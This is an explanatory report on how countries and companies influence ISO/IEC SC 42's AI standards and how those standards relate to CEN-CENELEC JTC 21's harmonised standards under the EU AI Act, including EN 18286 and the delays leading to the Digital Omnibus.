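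The other votes in Versailles weaken the case for reading this as a contest between China and the West. SC 42 sent six proposals to ballot there. The United States objected to the Chinese one and all three with Indian editors. Britain objected to four, including one with a South Korean editor. An Indian-edited proposal on the quality of generative AI output had the most objections, from Australia, Germany, Britain and the United States. Only the Japanese-edited proposal had none. Britain also opposed giving two existing projects more time, so it may simply have thought that SC 42 was taking on too much. China and Ireland recorded no objection or abstention on any of the meeting's 34 resolutions.

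### Which countries have influence?

On the September 2025 list, SC 42 had eleven convenors of its own across the working groups and joint groups. Three were Irish, two were Japanese, and Britain, China, France, Italy, Switzerland and the United States had one each, so European countries had seven of the eleven. If China has taken over WG 2, it has two, and the only American convenor is Northey, who represents the finance committee in JWG 7.

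Editorships are more evenly spread. In Versailles, SC 42 reappointed editors to 27 posts. Britain, Germany and Japan had four each, South Korea had three, Canada, China, India and the United States had two each, and four other countries had one each. The list understates China's part because it omits new proposals such as Ma's, and the two projects it lists with Chinese editors had already been published.

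An editor probably affects a given text more than a convenor does, because the editor handles the wording and proposes answers to comments. Editors need not come from large countries or represent a country. SC 42 appointed Barbara Ritah Atim of Uganda to edit a report on people and machines working in teams. It also backed Eric Sutherland of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, as editor of a vocabulary for AI in healthcare.

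China publishes larger numbers. In November 2026 it said it leads 29 foundational AI standards in ISO and IEC, a count not confined to SC 42. For SC 42 alone, SESEC reported eleven in December 2025, six published and five in progress. Only two of the six are full International Standards. The others are technical specifications, which need less agreement, and technical reports, which contain no requirements. One of the five projects in progress, on measuring performance, had an American co-editor, Michael Thieme, when SC 42 proposed it. Six publications would be about 15% of the 40 that SC 42 had published at the time, a substantial but not dominant share.

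A country can also lead work on a standard without committing to use it. China leads SC 42's work on the risks of generative AI, and experts from Alibaba Cloud who are involved in that work are also drafting a Chinese standard on the subject. They told colleagues that they would borrow the international framework but change the technical content so much that the result could not count as an adoption. Many Chinese experts wanted to publish the national version first. China has, however, adopted SC 42's terminology and management system standards.

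### Companies and civil society

Company influence is harder to measure, because experts sit in SC 42 as members of national delegations. The Indian list, unusually, gives affiliations, and most of the people it names for WG 2 come from business. In China, companies make up most of the mirror committee's membership. This suggests that companies do much of the work in both countries, but it doesn't prove that they decide the national positions.

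ISO listed 29 organisations in liaison with SC 42 in June 2026, not including other standards committees. At least ten represent industries or companies, including MedTech Europe, the Cloud Security Alliance and the certifiers' association TIC Council. Only three clearly represent consumers, workers or civil society. Several others, such as UNESCO and the OECD, are intergovernmental.

A liaison organization can influence a standard without having a vote. In October 2024, SC 42 approved a liaison with MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks. About a year later, MLCommons reported that two standards on AI testing, then about to be published, referred to its benchmarks. The drafters could use these benchmarks straight away, and consumer and human rights groups seldom have anything comparable to offer. These groups can object to a test, but they would usually need engineers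 and money to propose a better one.

The largest developers may not want to rely on this route. In September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were reportedly considering a standards body of their own.

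## SC 42 and the harmonised standards for the EU AI Act, 2021–2026

Companies gain a presumption that they comply with the EU's AI Act only by following harmonised standards, and none of SC 42's published standards is one. CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, are preparing the harmonised standards in their own AI committee, JTC 21. By late 2026 the European Commission had accepted one, a quality management standard that JTC 21 wrote itself rather than adopting from SC 42.

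### How the AI Act uses standards

Articles 9 to 15 of the Act set broad requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, on matters such as risk management, data, logging and human oversight. For example, a provider, the company that puts a system on the market, must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, but the Act specifies no figure or test. Standards are supposed to supply that detail.

The Commission described the procedure to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Commission first asks one or more of three recognised organisations (CEN, CENELEC and the telecommunications body ETSI) to write and adopt a standard. It then checks the text against the Act, in a review that its *General FAQ* calls substantive. If the standard passes, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

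Under Article 40, the legal effect depends on that last step. Authorities must then presume that a system built to the standard meets the requirements the standard covers, though they can still prove otherwise, as the Commission's Joint Research Centre paper *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* explains. A provider may ignore the standard but must then demonstrate compliance in its own way, probably at greater cost and with less certainty.

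A European standard has no such effect unless it is cited in the Official Journal. Several of SC 42's texts are now European standards, but none appears to have been cited there.

The procedure may change. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026) reports that the Commission has proposed a new law on European standardisation to replace Regulation 1025/2012, on which Article 40 relies.

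### The Vienna and Frankfurt Agreements

European and international committees can share work under the Vienna Agreement of 1991, which covers ISO and CEN, and the Frankfurt Agreement of 2016, which covers IEC and CENELEC. Under either agreement, the European side can adopt a finished international standard unchanged, or the two sides can develop a text together, with one side leading the drafting and the members of both voting in parallel.

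CEN-CENELEC created JTC 21 in 2021, partly to support SC 42's activities, according to the *Business Plan for JTC 21* (2022). But JTC 21 also has to write standards that underpin EU legislation and values, and an international standard may not fit that legislation.

SC 42 set up an ad hoc group to work with JTC 21. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *JTC 1/SC 42 Business Plan* (2024) reports that Working Group 2, on data, intended to review the ad hoc group's results for possible joint projects. The most ambitious plan for joint voting concerns TS 22440, a series on functional safety. In its 2025 plan, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 scheduled joint ballots on the series with JTC 21 and an IEC committee within twelve months, and publication within three years. The series was still under development in July 2026.

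TS 22440 is only a technical specification. Its drafters are considering turning it into a full standard later, which would probably be necessary before it could support the Act directly. JTC 21 had already met a similar problem with a technical report on the robustness of neural networks. It adopted the report but still needed another document to answer the Commission's request, and it warned in its notes that there was little more to put in one because the subject was at the frontier of research.

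SC 42 has not settled how far the two agreements apply to its work. Its 2025 plan lists the question among the challenges it has "successfully resolved", but the resolution is to keep cooperating on individual projects and keep talking with the leaders of JTC 1 and the ISO and IEC secretariats.

JTC 21 had by then turned down joint development of the most important standards, those on risk management and trustworthiness. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter*, which is for people outside the committees, reported in September 2024 that JTC 21 would write them alone because of "the specificities of the European context".

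### Why ISO/IEC 42001 and 23894 fell short

The main difference is that ISO/IEC 23894 starts from risks to an organisation's own objectives, while the Act is meant to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights, whatever the provider's objectives are. ISO/IEC 23894 is also guidance, so it sets no requirements for providers to meet.

ISO/IEC 42001 contains requirements, but they apply to an organisation's management system, while the Act applies to each high-risk system that a provider puts on the market. The standard also came out in December 2023, before the Act was final. According to Adam Leon Smith in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, the Commission's AI Office indicated in May 2024 that the standard did not fully match the final text. The entry for ISO/IEC 42001 in JTC 21's internal dashboard, which ETUC reproduced, reads "Will not be harmonised by the EC".

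A conscientious company could still use SC 42's standards to address much of what the Act covers, since they also deal with fairness, safety and effects on people. But a presumption of conformity would benefit any company that met the standard's wording, however careless it was. If the Commission had cited ISO/IEC 42001 as it stands, authorities would have had to give some legal weight to thresholds that companies had set for themselves.

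### What Article 17 would add for the recruitment company

EVS notes that hiring is one of the Act's high-risk uses. If the certified company that ranks job applicants sells its software in the EU, Article 17 will therefore require it to have a documented quality management system. BSI says this system must cover areas including regulatory compliance, design, data, risk, testing, technical documentation, product changes and monitoring after sale.

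The company already does some of this, such as monthly testing and internal audits, but it would still have to add several things:

- **A compliance strategy.** The company must write down how it will meet the Act, including the conformity assessment it will use and how it will handle later changes. Retraining the model after release could require a fresh assessment.
- **A file on the product.** Its statement of applicability explains which controls the organisation uses. The technical documentation has to describe the ranking system itself, in enough detail for an authority to judge it.
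- **Monitoring after sale.** The monthly test uses sample CVs, so the company would also need to collect evidence from employers about how the rankings work on real applicants.
- **Incident reporting.** The two missing test results were an internal matter. If the company found that its software had unlawfully discriminated against women for months, it might have to tell the authorities, and it needs a procedure for doing so.

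The Act does not set a minimum shortlisting ratio either, but it gives the company less freedom to choose one. The company would have to justify the remaining risk to applicants as acceptable, and an authority could disagree. JTC 21 set up a group on risk acceptability in 2024 as part of its work on a risk management standard, so providers may eventually get more help with this judgement.

A company with an existing ISO/IEC 42001 system would not have to start again. According to BSI's *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026), it can use the European quality management standard, EN 18286, with a mapping between the Act's duties and that system.

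### The case against separate European standards

Even with a mapping, two standards mean extra work, which is a greater burden for a firm of sixty people than for Amazon. If the recruitment company also sells in Canada and Japan, customers there may ask for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate while European authorities look for evidence based on EN 18286. The company then pays for two sets of documents, and perhaps two audits, covering many of the same routines.

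Separate standards could also weaken SC 42. If Europe writes its own, other countries have less reason to adopt SC 42's texts, and experts have less time for international drafting. Under World Trade Organization rules, standards bodies should build on international standards unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate. JTC 21 partly accepts this argument. According to its dashboard, the committee bases its work on international texts "wherever possible", to limit divergence and save time, and writes its own where that is necessary or more efficient.

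However, a European standard reduces fragmentation within Europe. CEN and CENELEC members must adopt it unchanged as a national standard, so a provider deals with one text across all member countries. The objection is strongest for vocabulary and test methods, where a different European text would bring few benefits, and weaker for risk and quality management, where the law already specifies whose interests matter.

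JTC 21 has mostly divided its work along these lines, but logging looks like an exception. JTC 21 agreed to develop ISO/IEC 24970, on AI system logging, jointly with SC 42, and then produced its own logging draft. That draft may simply turn the Act's wording into requirements that ISO/IEC 24970 does not contain, but a small company would have to read both documents to find out.

Some experts have also worked on standards in both committees. Smith edited the European quality management standard and leads SC 42's joint group on testing. Lauriane Aufrant edits JTC 21's work on natural language processing and convenes SC 42's group on the same subject. The 2024 dashboard listed Marta Janczarski as the editor for Europe's adoption of ISO/IEC 42001, shortly before SC 42 chose her to lead Working Group 1.

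### What JTC 21 has adopted, shared and written

In July 2026, JTC 21 had 18 published documents and 35 in development, compared with 44 and 48 for SC 42, according to *AI Act and Standardization* (2026) from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité. The paper's list of major publications includes five that JTC 21 wrote itself. If JTC 21 wrote only those five, the other thirteen published documents are mostly adopted or shared texts.

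The table gives the latest status found in that list, the 2024 dashboard, the catalogue in iTeh Standards' *CEN/CLC/JTC 21* and the standards bodies' records.

| Document | Subject | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| **Adopted from SC 42** | | |
| EN ISO/IEC 22989 and 23053 | Terminology; machine learning framework | Published 2023; amendments shared with SC 42 |
| EN ISO/IEC 8183 | Data life cycle | Published |
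| EN ISO/IEC 23894 | Risk guidance | Published 2024 |
| EN ISO/IEC 25059 | Quality model for AI systems | Published |
| EN ISO/IEC 42001 | Management system | Published March 2026 |
| **Developed with SC 42** | | |
| ISO/IEC TS 12791 | Treatment of unwanted bias | Published |
| ISO/IEC 12792 | Transparency taxonomy | International version published 2025 |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Logging | In development, July 2026 |
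| ISO/IEC 23282 | Testing language systems | In development, July 2026 |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Functional safety | In development, July 2026; joint ballot planned |
| **Written by JTC 21** | | |
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Published July 2026; cited October 2026 |
| EN 18274 | Competence of AI ethicists | Published 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Sent to members for enquiry, May 2026 |
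| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Sent to members for enquiry, May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-2 and 18229-3 | Transparency; human oversight | Draft, July 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Draft, July 2026; sent to members for enquiry |
| prEN 18283 and 18284 | Bias; datasets | Draft, July 2026 |
| prEN 18285 | Conformity assessment | Draft, July 2026 |

ISO/IEC 42001 shows that adopting a standard in Europe is separate from citing it under the Act. Belgium voted against activating the adoption project, and in 2024 JTC 21 was still unsure whether Europe needed it. Standards.ie's *EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026) dates the European edition to 18 March 2026, and BSI's *BS EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026) confirms that it has no technical differences from the 2023 text. The Estonian catalogue entry (EVS, 2026) lists "None" under related directives or regulations, so the EN prefix gives a certified company no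 new protection under the Act.

EN 18286 is the first standard published in support of the Act, as CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced in July. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July, and the Commission's decision citing it took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* also calls it the first harmonised standard of its kind.

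It is less clear how much the citation protects a provider. In its 2025 request for standards, the European Commission described the presumption as covering Articles 9 to 15, which concern the AI system itself. EN 18286 covers quality management, which is in Article 17. Before the standard came out, Smith wrote only that it would "hopefully" give a presumption for that article. A provider that follows EN 18286 must still show that its system meets Articles 9 to 15, and the standards for those articles are not ready.

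### Late standards and the Digital Omnibus

The Commission made its first request in May 2023, fourteen months before the EU published the Act, so JTC 21 began work without a final law. The deadline was April 2025, but in August 2024 all the projects answering the request were still being drafted. A Council of the EU timeline shows that the Commission issued a new request in 2025 and moved the deadline to August 2026, when the first high-risk duties were due to apply. Meeting that deadline would still have left providers almost no time to prepare.

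In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to save time by letting JTC 21 publish a draft without the usual formal vote if members approved it at the enquiry stage. Comments from the enquiry would then wait for the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), which calls the measure exceptional and temporary. The enquiry remained open to all national members and stakeholders, but if a consumer group found a serious flaw at that point, the standard could still be published without a fix.

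The EU also changed the law's timetable. The Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), came into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products that EU safety law already covers to 2 August 2028. According to the second recital, compliance costs were heavier than expected partly because of the "delayed preparation of standards" and partly because of delays in setting up national authorities and conformity assessment. Late standards therefore explain only part of the postponement.

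The new dates look achievable for the standards furthest along. EN 18286 went to enquiry in late 2025, was published about eight months later and was cited three months after that. At the same pace, the risk management draft that went to members in May 2026 (CEN-CENELEC, *AI Risk Management*, 2026) would be cited by about spring 2027. The recruitment company would then have more than six months to apply it. A failed enquiry or a critical review by the Commission could easily use up that time, and some other drafts seem to be further behind.

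The fast pace also makes the work harder for outsiders to follow. JTC 21 has a task group on inclusiveness, and the consumer organisation ANEC and the equality network Equinet have contributed documents to its working groups. The Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, nevertheless asked the Commission in November 2026 to make the development of AI standards more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

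### Did Europe adopt China's data quality standard?

ISO/IEC 5259-4 describes a process for managing the quality of data used in machine learning. China led its development, and ISO and IEC published it in 2024. Fan Kefeng, a vice-president of the institute that runs China's mirror committee, said in November 2026 that "relevant EU bodies" had adopted the standard as an important technical reference for assessing AI compliance. Fu Lili (2026) reported the remark in *我国牵头研制29项人工智能基础共性国际标准*, which covered a press conference where China also gave the number of international AI standards it leads.

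European documents support a weaker version of this claim. In September 2024 ETUC reported a vote in a JTC 21 working group on a project to adopt the whole ISO/IEC 5259 series directly as European standards. JTC 21 has also published a technical report that guides readers through international standards on data, which could loosely count as a reference. However, CEN and CENELEC are associations of national standards organisations, including some from outside the EU, and are not EU bodies.

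There is no sign that ISO/IEC 5259-4 has a formal role in compliance with the Act. EN 18286 is the only AI Act standard known to have a citation, and JTC 21 is writing its own standard on the quality and governance of datasets, prEN 18284, which may borrow from the Chinese-led ISO/IEC 5259-4. A provider that followed ISO/IEC 5259-4 in late 2026 might have had better data and useful evidence to show an authority, but it would not have been presumed to meet the Act's requirements.
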